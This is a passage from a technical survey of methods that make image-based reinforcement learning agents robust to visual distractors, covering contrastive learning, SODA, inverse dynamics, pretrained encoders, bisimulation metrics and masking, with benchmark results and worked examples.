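The InfoNCE loss falls when the encoder keeps any information that two crops of an image share and that differs between images. On clean images, this information is mainly the pose of the body, but it also includes the background video if one is playing.

If a batch contains the walker in the same pose twice, once in front of a street and once in front of a forest, the two count as different images. The contrastive loss therefore falls when their vectors move apart, even though the right action is the same for both. Srivastava and colleagues found that CURL's scores fell with more training videos, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

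One reply is that the crops cause the problem, not the loss. *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (2020) argues that the choice of views controls what the encoder learns, because the encoder learns the information the views share. If each view has a different background, the background doesn't help match them, and the encoder can discard it. *ReCoRe* (2023) applies this principle to a world model, using images with randomly changed visual styles as the views.

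Some choices of views do not help with distractors. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common alternative that treats images close together in time as matching views. Neighbouring frames of a background video look almost the same, so the video would still help the encoder match the images.

The reply is correct, but it leaves the designer with the same guess as data augmentation, because the best views depend on the task.

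### SODA: altered images for the encoder, clean ones for the policy

Hansen and Wang's SODA (soft data augmentation) uses a clean image and a strongly altered copy as its two views. A slowly updated copy of the encoder, followed by a small network, turns the clean image into a target vector z\*. The main encoder processes the altered image, and further small networks use its output to produce a prediction ẑ of that target. The loss is

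L = ‖ẑ/‖ẑ‖ − z\*/‖z\*‖‖²

which is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 2 if they are at right angles. SODA alternates between this loss and ordinary SAC updates, which use only clean images (apart from small random crops).

Unlike InfoNCE, this loss doesn't compare different images, so an encoder that gave every image the same vector would have zero loss. Hansen and Wang argue that this outcome is unlikely in practice because the policy needs information from the same encoder, and because earlier work found such solutions unstable when the target keeps changing.

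Training the policy only on unaugmented images, as SODA does, made a large difference with random convolution. On video-easy, SAC trained directly on convolved images averaged 277, while SODA with the same augmentation averaged 583. With overlay, the gap was much smaller, with SAC averaging 743 and SODA 810.

SODA still depends on a suitable augmentation. In the task where a robot arm pushes a cube, SODA with overlay scored 18.0 with new colours and 13.9 with video backgrounds, above the basic agent's 7.2 and 0.9. With random convolution, it scored 1.4 and −4.5.

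### Predicting the agent's own actions

An inverse dynamics model looks at two consecutive images and predicts the action that the agent took between them. If f is the encoder and g is a small network, the loss is

L = ‖a − g(f(o), f(o′))‖²

The designer doesn't have to choose an augmentation, because the agent's own actions supply the answers.

The exogenous model from the first section shows why this should help. Let s be the task state and e the irrelevant part of the scene, such as ducks on a pond. If the policy depends only on s, Bayes' rule gives the probability of action a as

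P(a | s, e, s′, e′) = π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a) T(e′ | e) / Σ_b π(b | s) T(s′ | s, b) T(e′ | e)

The factor T(e′ | e) is the same for every action, so it cancels. The ducks provide no information about the action, and the encoder can ignore them without increasing the loss.

An encoder trained with an inverse model doesn't have to ignore distractors, because the loss doesn't penalize keeping useless information. *Ignorance is Bliss* (2023) tested inverse models on data with background videos and found that a low inverse loss did not always produce a robust encoder.

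*Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2020) uses inverse dynamics in an agent called PAD, which keeps learning after deployment. During training, both the reward and the inverse-dynamics loss shape the encoder. After deployment there is no reward, but the agent's actions are still available, so PAD uses the inverse-dynamics loss to update the encoder once per time step. The final layers of the policy stay unchanged.

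The average returns show how much comes from the extra loss in training and how much from the later updates:

| Visual change | Tasks | SAC | SAC + inverse loss | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colours | 9 | 467 | 489 | 532 |
| Video backgrounds | 8 | 497 | 533 | 569 |
| Added objects | 5 | 583 | 677 | 698 |

With added objects, most of the improvement came before deployment, as one would expect if inverse dynamics teaches an encoder to ignore things the agent can't move. With new colours, the updates after deployment mattered more, and they worked best when they accumulated over the episode. When Hansen and colleagues undid each update after one step, the average with new colours was only 497.

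The self-supervised task has to suit the agent's main task. In a maze game with a few discrete actions, updating the encoder with the inverse loss lowered the score in all four test settings, while updating it by predicting how far an image had been rotated raised the score in all four.

When a real robot had to push a cube across a patterned tablecloth, PAD succeeded in 88% of 25 trials and SAC in 60%. The cloth also increased friction, so part of PAD's advantage may come from adapting to the physics.

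*Agent-Controller Representations* (2022) points out that models based on single steps can ignore irrelevant noise but may also lose part of the agent's own state. For example, suppose an agent moves one place left or right at each step along a corridor with numbered positions. An encoder could keep only the remainder after dividing the position by 3. A change in the remainder from 0 to 1 then means "right" and a change from 0 to 2 means "left", so the remainders are enough to predict every action perfectly, but the encoder gives positions 1 and 4 the same value.

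Multi-step inverse models fix this by predicting the first action from two images several steps apart. If the agent starts at position 1 and takes three steps, it may end at 4 or at −2. Both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, but the first action was "right" if the agent ended at 4 and "left" if it ended at −2, so the encoder has to distinguish them. Efroni and colleagues prove that their multi-step method filters out exogenous noise when the dynamics are nearly deterministic.

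An agent may need information about things it can't control, as a driver needs to see traffic lights. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) found that an inverse loss failed to preserve this kind of information when the training data came from random actions. If the data came from a driver who stops at red, the light would help to predict the driver's action.

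*Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) warns that multi-step inverse models can also make the opposite mistake and keep a distractor that happens to vary with things the agent influences. The paper's method removes these correlations by randomizing the actions, but random actions also remove an inverse model's reason to keep the traffic light.

Recent world models use an inverse loss to prevent the encoder from collapsing. Without this loss, the encoder in *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) mapped all test images of a moving dot to essentially the same vector. *CF-JEPA* (2026) found that the loss also gives some protection against distractors, but the model still collapsed on a reaching task, perhaps because the thin arm covers few pixels.

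### PIE-G: features from ordinary photographs

*Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Xue and colleagues, 2022) introduces an agent called PIE-G. Its encoder is a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. The encoder's weights stay fixed while DrQ-v2 learns a policy from its features.

PIE-G uses features from the second of the network's four main layers, which still show outlines clearly. On the walking task with new colours, it scored 884 with these features and 306 with those from the last layer. PIE-G also keeps updating its batch normalization, which rescales features by their average and spread, so the scaling adjusts to the test images. RRL, an earlier agent with a pretrained ResNet, scored 46 on the walking task in a test where PIE-G scored 600. Yuan and colleagues attribute this gap to PIE-G's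 choice of layer and its continued updating of batch normalization.

PIE-G extended a rapid rise in scores on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. The first two columns are averages over five tasks, and the last is an average over the two walker tasks and the cart-and-pole:

| Agent | color-hard | video-easy | video-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURL | 497 | 526 | 72 |
| RAD | 568 | 521 | 132 |
| PAD | 652 | 660 | 165 |
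| SODA, overlay | 826 | 810 | 527 |
| SVEA, overlay | 889 | 848 | 535 |
| PIE-G | – | 835 | 618 |

(Yuan and colleagues used a different set of tasks for new colours, where PIE-G averaged 785 and SVEA 755.)

CURL did no better than RAD overall, so its contrastive loss didn't measurably improve transfer here. PAD isn't strictly comparable with the others because it keeps learning during the test. PIE-G's largest gains on video-hard were on two tasks outside the table's last column. It scored 762 on finger spin, compared with 335 for SVEA, and 786 on ball-in-cup catch, compared with 403 for SVEA.

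These scores do not show the effect of pretraining alone, because PIE-G also trains its policy on images with random overlay. A test with a simulated robot arm better isolates that effect, since PIE-G used no overlay there. When the colours of both the arm and the platform changed, DrQ-v2's return fell from 204 to 0.8 and PIE-G's from 199 to 44. The pretrained encoder helped, but PIE-G still lost more than three-quarters of its return.

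Training PIE-G's encoder further on the control task made transfer worse, lowering its score on the walking task in video-hard from 600 to 455. ImageNet's labels were not essential, since an encoder pretrained with a contrastive loss scored 585.

### Generalizing without extra images

SODA, SVEA and PIE-G rely on photographs from outside the task. Batra and Sukhatme (2024) object in *Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation* that random overlay may make the training images so similar to the test images that the test no longer measures generalization. Their agent, ALDA, trains only on images from the original task.

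ALDA's encoder describes each frame with 12 numbers, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the frame from them. The aim is for each number to describe one thing, such as the angle of the torso, a property known as disentanglement. Each number has its own list of 12 permitted values. If the encoder outputs f_j for the j-th number and the permitted values are v_jk, ALDA replaces f_j with

z_j = Σₖ wₖ v_jk, where wₖ is proportional to exp(−β |f_j − v_jk|)

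With β = 100, this almost always picks the nearest permitted value. If the permitted values run from −1 to 1 and an unfamiliar background pushes one number to 1.7, ALDA moves it back to 1 and leaves the other eleven numbers unchanged. The policy therefore receives only the kinds of values it received in training.

Batra and Sukhatme tested ALDA on four tasks with extreme new colours, and with a shaking camera plus background videos. It beat every competing agent except SVEA trained with overlay, which it matched on some tasks. All the agents did badly with the shaking camera and videos. When SVEA was trained with mild colour changes instead of overlay, ALDA did better than SVEA on the walker with extreme colours and matched it with the shaking camera and videos.

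The explanation for ALDA's success is less certain. Lowering β to 1 blends many permitted values instead of picking the nearest one, but this had little or no effect on transfer. A blend still falls within the range of permitted values, so limiting the range may matter more than recalling an exact value.

Batra and Sukhatme also offer a proof that augmentation is a weak form of disentanglement. They argue that if the Q-values don't change when an irrelevant factor changes, no single number in the encoder's output can mix relevant and irrelevant factors. The proof seems to miss a case. If one number is s + e and another is e, where s is relevant and e is irrelevant, the critic can subtract the second from the first to recover s. Its Q-values then don't depend on e, even though the first number mixes the two factors.

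### When pretrained encoders help

*DMC-VB* tests encoders for offline learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded data. The dataset covers three locomotion tasks (a walker, a cheetah and a humanoid) and seven mazes for a four-legged "ant". Each component dataset has a million steps of images and true states, and the recordings come from policies that range from random to expert. The locomotion scenes come in three versions, with no distractors, static distractors or moving distractors, while the mazes vary in the textures and colours of their floors and walls.

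DMC-VB compared four kinds of encoder with a network that learned to copy recorded actions directly from images. It trained each encoder, froze it, and then trained a policy on the encoder's vectors to copy the same actions. The test scenes had new distractors of the same kind as those in training.

Direct copying was the best method overall. Inverse dynamics matched it on the locomotion tasks, and the other three encoders did worse. One was trained to reconstruct images, one was trained to predict its own future vectors, and the third was DINO, a network pretrained on photographs. In the mazes, all the pretrained encoders reduced performance.

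To see what each encoder had kept, the researchers trained decoders to recover the image and the true state from its vectors. Direct copying and inverse dynamics gave the worst images and the most accurate states, so they had discarded the background and kept the pose. The reconstruction encoder and DINO gave better images but less accurate states.

With only 20 expert episodes, pretraining an encoder on a large set of mediocre recordings improved the policies, especially when there were distractors. Adding those recordings to the expert data made direct imitation worse, because the policy also copied the mediocre actions.

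The results for DINO and PIE-G may seem to conflict because PIE-G was tested zero-shot, while the DMC-VB policies that used DINO trained with distractors. DINO was also at a disadvantage because it needs images of 224 by 224 pixels. DMC-VB padded its 64 by 64 images to that size, so the scene filled only about 8% of the input.

Newer work confirms that pretrained features contain a lot of irrelevant detail. *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (2025) finds that this detail makes robot policies fragile, and that adding a small trainable layer to select the relevant features helps, even with the encoder unchanged. In *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), a planner that used DINO features directly was not robust to new backgrounds. Adding a small encoder trained with a bisimulation objective eliminated the average drop in success. The same objective without pretrained features left an average drop of 29.4%, so both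 the objective and the pretrained features were necessary.

The kind of pretraining also matters. *Ego Guidance* (2026) trained robot policies to predict features of future images and tested them under the changes in LIBERO-Plus. Success was 76.2% with features from SigLIP2 and 74.9% with DINOv2, both general-purpose vision models, but 60.0% with features designed to reconstruct images. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), a DINOv2 encoder reached 97.0% on the standard LIBERO tasks, which involved no visual shift, and a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet reached 74.5%, but the two encoders also had different architectures.

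No encoder has eliminated the problem of visual distractors and background shifts. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) tested several encoders with changed lighting and with a book and a toy tower added to the scene. Success fell for all of them, though the paper's own encoder still performed best.

The benefit of pretraining also depends on the learning algorithm. In *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every pretrained encoder beat a randomly initialized one on three robot tasks when PPO trained the policy. With EXPO, only the paper's own encoder beat it. PPO updates the encoder through both the policy and the critic, while EXPO uses only the critic's error. The paper suggests that features good for predicting actions help the policy directly but may contain little information about future reward, which the critic has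 to predict.

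## Bisimulation metrics: grouping images by what happens next

Bisimulation groups images together if they lead to the same rewards, now and later, however different they look. A bisimulation metric turns this rule into a distance, and several agents train their encoders to reproduce that distance between encoded images. An encoder can learn from this which details matter for a particular task, unlike with contrastive losses and pretrained features, which don't depend on the reward.

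### From groups to distances

The idea comes from the theory of concurrent computer systems. Applied to a task with states s and u, it calls them bisimilar if two conditions hold for every action a:

- both states give the same reward, r(s, a) = r(u, a);
- both have the same probability of leading into each group G of bisimilar states, P(G | s, a) = P(G | u, a).

Bisimulation is stricter than a rule that groups states if every fixed series of actions leads to the same rewards with the same probabilities. Suppose a robot has to pick which of two boxes contains a ball, and the boxes open before it picks in one state but stay shut in the other. Any choice fixed in advance is right half the time in both states, so the looser rule would group them, even though a robot that can look first is always right when the boxes open. Bisimulation separates them because only one leads to a state in which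 the robot knows where the ball is.

Exact equality is too strict for continuous tasks, where a reward difference of 0.001 would put two almost identical states in different groups. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup therefore replaced the yes-or-no answer with a distance in 2004. With the usual weights, it is

d(s, u) = maxₐ [ |r(s, a) − r(u, a)| + γ W₁(P(· | s, a), P(· | u, a)) ]

The first term compares immediate rewards, and the second compares the two distributions of next states using the Wasserstein distance W₁, often known as the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, W₁ is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. The distance travelled is measured by d itself, so the definition is recursive. One can solve it by starting with d = 0 for all pairs and applying the formula repeatedly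 until the values converge.

The maximum over actions is impractical with continuous actions, and it also counts differences that appear only after actions no sensible agent would take. Castro's policy-dependent version, published in 2020, compares what happens when the agent follows its policy π:

d^π(s, u) = |r^π(s) − r^π(u)| + γ W₁(P^π(· | s), P^π(· | u))

Here r^π and P^π are the reward and next-state distribution averaged over the policy's actions.

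### Working out the distances by hand

A hypothetical walker has three poses and follows a fixed policy, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. An upright walker earns a reward of 1 per step and stays upright. A fallen walker earns 0 and stays down. A leaning walker earns 1 and then recovers or falls with equal probability.

Two images show the upright walker, one in front of a street video and one in front of a forest video. Their rewards are equal, so the first term is 0. The next images also show upright walkers in front of a street and a forest. The calculation starts with all distances at 0, so the first round gives 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, as does every later round. If each video can continue in several ways, the Wasserstein term is still 0, because every street image can be matched with a forest image of the same pose at distance 0.

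The upright and fallen walkers differ by 1 in reward, and their next states are the same pair. Their distance D therefore satisfies D = 1 + 0.9D, which gives D = 10.

The leaning and upright walkers earn the same reward now, but the leaning walker has a 50% chance of falling next. Moving that probability from the fallen pose to the upright pose gives 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the distance between the two walkers is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The distance between the leaning and fallen walkers is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5.

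The leaning and upright walkers may differ in only a few pixels, while the street and forest backgrounds differ in almost all of them. But the metric gives a distance of 4.5 between the two poses and 0 between the two backgrounds.

In this example, the distances also equal the differences in value, since the three poses have values of 10, 5.5 and 0. In general, the distance between two states can be larger than their difference in value but never smaller, so an encoder that preserved the distances exactly would never merge two states with different values.

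### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Listing the distances between all possible images is impossible. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, instead train an encoder whose output vectors are as far apart as the metric requires. Their agent is DBC, short for Deep Bisimulation for Control. Each update of its encoder has five steps:

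1. The program draws a batch of transitions from the replay buffer and pairs each one with a transition from a shuffled copy of the batch.
2. The encoder turns the two images in each pair into vectors zᵢ and zⱼ.
3. A learned dynamics model takes each vector and the recorded action and predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next vector.
4. The program adds the difference in rewards to the discounted distance between the two predictions. It treats the result as a fixed target.
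5. It adjusts the encoder to bring the distance between zᵢ and zⱼ closer to this target.

The loss is

L = ( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ W₂(P̂ᵢ, P̂ⱼ) )²

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the numbers in the two vectors, and P̂ᵢ and P̂ⱼ are the predicted distributions. DBC uses the 2-Wasserstein distance W₂, which squares the distances moved, because it has a simple formula for Gaussians:

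W₂² = ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ‖Σᵢ^½ − Σⱼ^½‖²

The μ's are the means and the Σ's are the covariance matrices. Suppose each vector has just one number, and the model predicts a mean of 2 with standard deviation 1 for one image and a mean of 5 with standard deviation 5 for the other. Then W₂ = √(3² + 4²) = 5. With rewards of 0.8 and 0.3 and γ = 0.99, the target distance is 0.5 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.45. If the encoder currently puts the images 7 apart, the loss is 1.55², or about 2.4, and the update moves them closer together.

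DBC adds this loss to SAC, and the critic's error still trains the encoder. The dynamics model learns to predict the encoder's vector for the next image. Neither part has to reconstruct pixels.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much value information such an encoder can lose. For this they multiply the reward difference by 1 − c and the future term by c, where c is at least γ. If one merges all states within a distance ε of each other, and the learned distances are wrong by at most ℒ, the optimal values before and after merging differ by at most

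(2ε + 2ℒ) / ((1 − γ)(1 − c))

The bound shrinks to zero as both errors vanish, but it is very loose in practice. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = c = 0.99, the bound equals 20,000 × (ε + ℒ). The largest possible value is 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε + ℒ is below 0.005, which is half a percent of the largest possible distance, 1. A trained network is unlikely to be that accurate for every pair of images.

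### Videos and highways

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on nine Control Suite tasks with ten random seeds each. The backgrounds were plain, drifting coloured circles, or natural videos, and the circles and videos appeared during training. On plain backgrounds, SLAC, which learns a model that reconstructs images, was generally the best agent. With videos, DBC's learning curves were substantially better than those of SLAC and of agents that used a reconstruction or contrastive loss in place of the bisimulation loss.

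DBC trained with the coloured circles also ignored natural video backgrounds without further training, although it had never seen backgrounds of that kind. New policies also learned to stand and run from the output of a frozen encoder trained on the walking task, because the new rewards depend on the same parts of the state. An encoder trained for walking would probably be useless for picking up objects, since objects don't affect the reward for walking.

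The driving experiment used CARLA, a realistic simulator. The agent had 1,000 time steps to drive as far as possible along a highway with 20 other vehicles. Five roof cameras gave it a 300-degree view, which included irrelevant details such as clouds, shadows and the position of the sun. The reward was the distance covered in metres, minus penalties for collisions and steering.

One competitor was DeepMDP, an agent from 2019 whose encoder learns by predicting the next reward and its own next vector. After 100,000 training steps, the averages over 100 episodes were:

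| | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes (100 m) | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Distance driven (m) | 123 | 107 | 179 |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |
| Average steering | 16.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Average braking | 1.3% | 4.3% | 1.6% |

DBC drove 45% farther than SAC and steered more smoothly, though DeepMDP's crashes were less severe. Measured by the training reward, DBC's final performance was 46.8% better than the next best agent's. The learning curves use only three seeds, and none of the agents drove well.

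### Collapse when rewards are rare

If an agent has not yet found any reward, every reward difference in its replay buffer is 0. DBC's loss is then 0 for an encoder that gives all images the same vector. Training moves towards this solution because each target is about 0.99 times the current distance. After 100 such rounds, distances would shrink to 37% of their original size. Distances can instead grow in every round if the dynamics model overestimates them by more than about 1%, because the discount no longer compensates.

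Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, identified both failures, collapse and explosion, and warned that sparse rewards make the method especially fragile. Their remedy has three parts:

- They limit the length of the vectors. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no two states can be more than 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 apart, so a length of 50 is enough.
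- They pay the agent an extra reward for reaching states that its dynamics model predicts badly. This encourages exploration and creates reward differences where the task offers none.
- They train the encoder to predict the agent's actions as well, which forces it to keep some information even when all rewards are equal.

The improved agent did well on classic control tasks with sparse rewards and artificial distractors, and on harder image-based tasks. But Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong had to set the strength of the last two parts by trial and error.

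*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces the difference between observed rewards with the difference between rewards drawn from a learned reward model, and proves that the resulting distance does not collapse to zero. However, if the data contains no rewards, any differences must come from the model's uncertainty or errors. Such differences may keep the vectors apart without separating the poses from the backgrounds.

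### Dependence on the policy

DBC's loss is based on the policy-dependent metric, which creates a circular problem because the metric is guaranteed to ignore the background only if the policy already does. In the worked example, the distance between the two backgrounds was 0 because the walker's policy did not depend on the background. Luo and colleagues prove that this holds for any policy that ignores the background, but not for policies in general.

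Even under an optimal policy, the distance between two images of the same state can be large when their backgrounds differ. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent can choose between 0.9 points now and 1 point at the next step, with nothing afterwards. Both options are worth 0.9, so an optimal policy may take the first in front of a street and the second in front of a forest. The immediate rewards then differ by 0.9 and the next rewards by 1, so the distance between the two images is 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. An encoder that reproduces this distance has to keep information about the background, which allows the policy to keep using it.

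Zhang and colleagues prove that the metric converges as the policy improves towards an optimal one, so the target does not keep moving forever. However, the metric may converge to a version that still separates images by background. The original metric, which takes a maximum over actions, avoids this problem but is too hard to compute.

### Errors in the estimates

DBC also introduces error by comparing single recorded rewards, which come from actions that older policies took, while the metric compares *average* rewards. If a state gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, its average reward is 0.5 whatever the background, so the reward difference between two images of that state should be 0. But two recorded rewards from that state differ half of the time, so the average difference in the loss is 0.5.

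RAP, a method that Chen and Pan published in 2022, corrects this by subtracting the variance of each reward:

√( E[(r₁ − r₂)²] − Var(r₁) − Var(r₂) )

In the example, this is √(0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25) = 0, as required. RAP has to learn the variances, so the correction is only as accurate as its estimates of them.

The dynamics model adds errors, and a Gaussian can't represent a walker that will either recover or fall. MICo (Castro and colleagues, 2021) avoids such a model by using the next images from the replay buffer. It takes the average distance between independently drawn next states, rather than searching for the way to match the two distributions that gives the smallest average distance. This is much easier to compute, but it gives a state with a random outcome a nonzero distance from itself. Two images of the leaning walker would be 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 apart, because half of the time one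 walker recovers and the other falls.

SimSR (Zang and colleagues, 2022) also samples next states, but from a learned model. It scales all vectors to the same length and compares only their directions. Policy similarity embeddings, from Agarwal and colleagues, compare what optimal policies do in two states. The resulting similarity replaces the yes-or-no matches in a contrastive loss, so images can count as partly alike.

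### Seven agents in 370 configurations

Most of the early evidence for these methods came from a few tasks with greyscale videos, and the agents usually combined the metric loss with other changes. Luo and colleagues therefore used one code base to compare DBC, MICo, RAP, SimSR and DBC-normed, which adds Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's limit on vector length to DBC. They also tested two agents without a metric loss, plain SAC and DeepMDP.

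DeepMDP trains its encoder f with two losses:

L_reward = (R(f(o), a) − r)²
L_next = −log P(f(o′) | f(o), a)

Here R and P are learned models that predict the reward and the next vector. The second loss is known as self-prediction. Minimizing both losses requires the vectors to capture the same information as bisimulation, since states with the same vector must have similar rewards and similar futures, but neither loss compares two states directly. DBC's released code also contains both losses, unlike the formula in its paper.

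The 370 configurations consist of:

- 200 in which the agent receives measurements of the state plus irrelevant random numbers (20 tasks and 10 noise settings);
- 30 in which a random matrix also mixes the relevant and irrelevant numbers (6 tasks and 5 settings);
- 84 with images, tested on the same kind of background and the same videos as in training (14 tasks and 6 backgrounds);
- 56 with images and new backgrounds (14 tasks and 4 backgrounds).

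In the image tasks, the background fills between 92.6% and 99.7% of the picture. Agents trained for about two million steps with five seeds per task. When the backgrounds matched those in training, their average returns over the 14 tasks were:

| Agent | Plain | Greyscale video | Colour video | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 675 | 654 | 645 | 497 |
| DeepMDP | 699 | 661 | 560 | 529 |
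| DBC | 513 | 288 | 259 | 384 |
| DBC-normed | 692 | 481 | 470 | 465 |
| MICo | 707 | 709 | 695 | 526 |
| RAP | 801 | 726 | 618 | 618 |
| SimSR | 675 | 649 | 615 | 564 |

Greyscale video backgrounds lowered plain SAC's return by only 3%, so they are a weak test of a method for removing distractors. Random noise, redrawn for every pixel at every step, was the hardest background for most agents.

DBC was the worst agent with every background, and it lost 44% of its return with greyscale videos. On the sparse-reward version of the cart-and-pole task, it scored 732 with a plain background and 0 with either kind of video, while SAC scored 651 and 706 with videos. That is what a collapse would look like, though a score can't confirm the cause. DBC-normed scored 306 and 46 on the same task, so limiting the vectors' length was not a complete cure. (Luo and colleagues left out the exploration reward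 and the prediction of actions to isolate the metric.)

RAP had the highest average with plain backgrounds, greyscale videos and random noise. But with greyscale videos, its lead over SAC comes largely from one task, reaching a target, where RAP scored 972 and SAC 314. On the other 13 tasks, RAP averaged 707 and SAC 680. RAP's advantage is weak evidence for the metric, because Luo and colleagues found that RAP's published settings almost switch off metric learning. They kept those settings in their comparison, along with RAP's learning rates and larger vectors.

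MICo allows a cleaner comparison, since it adds a metric loss to SAC but no predictions. It beat SAC by an average of 55 points with greyscale videos and 50 with colour videos. The pendulum swing-up task accounts for about two-thirds of the gain with greyscale videos and nine-tenths with colour videos. Results on that task varied enormously between seeds, so MICo's advantage may be partly luck.

When the agents received measurements instead of images, SimSR was clearly the best. To find out why, Luo and colleagues added layer normalization, which rescales each vector by its own average and spread, to the encoders on six of these tasks. DeepMDP's average return rose from 364 to 790, slightly above SimSR's 776. In a separate test, SimSR did much worse without self-prediction. Self-prediction and normalization therefore seem to explain most of SimSR's success.

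### How much does the metric loss add?

Returns are an indirect measure of whether an encoder removes distractors. Luo and colleagues also measured this directly, using what they call the denoising factor. For each image, they render the same state with other backgrounds and calculate the average distance between the vectors, Pos. They also calculate the average distance to the vectors of randomly chosen images, Neg. The denoising factor is

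DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

A perfect encoder gives the same vector for every background, so Pos = 0 and DF = 1. If Pos is 1 and Neg is 4, DF is 0.6. If changing the background moves the vector as much as switching to a random image, DF is 0.

Two agents' denoising factors aren't strictly comparable, because each agent visits different states. Luo and colleagues therefore let a SAC agent collect the data and trained a second encoder on it, using only the loss under study. The second encoder had no effect on the agent's behaviour. They used the same six tasks with measurements and random numbers for the main comparison.

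Metric losses alone removed some noise, but less than self-prediction alone. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally brought no further improvement, and adding reward prediction brought little. MICo's denoising factor stayed fairly low, as expected, because its metric can assign a nonzero distance between a state and itself.

These results cast more doubt on the usual explanation for the success of bisimulation agents than on the theory. The exact metric does remove distractors, but the learned approximations seem to add little to simpler losses, and they slow training. In tests with images, DBC's updates took 2.0 times as long as SAC's, while DeepMDP's took 1.4 times as long.

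They also conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that DBC beats DeepMDP. Some of the difference may come from settings, since the DBC paper lists learning rates of 10⁻⁵ for the actor, critic and encoder, whereas Luo and colleagues used 10⁻³ for most agents. But others have also got poor results from DBC. On the walking task with greyscale videos, it scored 147 in the new study, about as low as in Srivastava and colleagues' tests and far below the published 550. Luo and colleagues also cite a study by Tomar and colleagues, in which a simple agent with reward prediction and self-prediction beat DBC on image tasks with distractors.

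The comparison included neither contrastive nor reconstruction losses, so it does not show whether bisimulation beats them. It also covers only SAC-based agents on control tasks, mostly locomotion. The isolated experiments used only noise that was new at every step, which a self-predicting encoder could discard to make its task easier. Discarding a background that stays the same brings no such benefit, because it is already easy to predict.

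### Bisimulation without rewards

*JEPA-Bisim* addresses exactly that weakness of self-prediction. It starts from DINO-WM, a planner that predicts future DINOv2 features and picks the actions expected to bring it closest to an image of the goal. A small added encoder turns those features into shorter vectors w, and a transition model T predicts how they change. For two recorded situations, the bisimulation loss is

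L = ( ‖w − w′‖ − γ ‖T(w, a) − T(w′, a′)‖ )²

This is close to DBC's loss without the reward term. The planner trains without rewards so that it can later pursue any goal. In a test on the maze task, a reward predictor's error quickly fell to almost zero and contributed little to training. Leaving out the reward term weakens the theoretical guarantee, and the bound on planning errors grows in proportion to the number of steps planned.

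Without rewards, mapping every image to the same vector always satisfies this loss, so collapse is a danger on every task. A common safeguard requires the vectors to vary by a minimum amount in every direction. With DINOv2 features, however, the direction of greatest variation mostly reflects the background and layout, which this rule would help to preserve. *JEPA-Bisim* therefore enforces variation in every direction except that one.

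In the maze task, a ball had to reach a target, and the tests changed the background or added moving dots. Training used the original images, except for a version of DINO-WM that also saw randomized backgrounds. Over 50 pairs of starting points and goals, the success rates were:

| Planner | Original background | Strongest colour gradient | Average relative loss over five changes |
|---|---|---|---|
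| DINO-WM | 80% | 48% | 21.5% |
| DINO-WM, randomized backgrounds | 82% | 64% | 7.8% |
| *JEPA-Bisim* | 78% | 78% | −3.1% |

The negative loss means success was slightly higher with changed images, but one episode changes the success rate by two percentage points, so the difference is probably due to chance. On a harder task, pushing a T-shaped block with only 1,000 training samples, *JEPA-Bisim* succeeded less often than DINO-WM on the original background (36% against 48%). With changed images, *JEPA-Bisim* averaged about 33%, while DINO-WM fell to about 25%.

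The improvement in robustness is large, but it may not come mainly from the bisimulation loss. Compared with DINO-WM, the new planner also compresses each image patch from 384 numbers to 32 and adds the variation rule. After 50 epochs of training with the bisimulation loss and the ordinary variation rule, vectors for the same maze position still differed according to the background. They moved closer together over the next 40 epochs, after the modified rule took effect. The extra training may have helped, but *JEPA-Bisim* describes the bisimulation encoder without the modified rule as only a partial fix.

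## Masks and world models that leave the background out

A bisimulation encoder receives the whole image and has to learn what to discard. Masking methods are more direct. They blank out irrelevant pixels or train the critic not to rely on them. World models have a related problem, because many of them learn by reconstructing whole images, including the background.

### MaDi: a mask learned from reward

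*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024) puts a small network called the Masker in front of an ordinary actor-critic agent. For each pixel in a frame, the Masker outputs a number between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies the pixel's colour values by this number, so 0 turns the pixel black and 1 leaves it unchanged. The encoder, actor and critic receive only the masked image, in both training and testing. The Masker has three convolutional layers and about 10,000 weights, which makes the agent only 0.2% larger.

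The Masker has no labels and no loss of its own. It learns from the critic's error, which pushes it in two directions:

- If the Masker hides a pixel that the critic needs, the critic's error rises, and the next update makes the pixel brighter.
- If the Masker lets an irrelevant pixel through, the critic's input varies for no reason. MaDi trains its critic as SVEA does, on a clean copy of each image and a copy blended with a random photograph. The same stored state therefore appears with many backgrounds but always has the same target value. Darkening the background makes the input steadier and the error smaller.

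The second effect depends on the augmentation, as an ablation on the video-hard test shows. Adding the Masker raised SAC's average return from 175 to 183 without overlaid photographs, and SVEA's from 481 to 664 with them.

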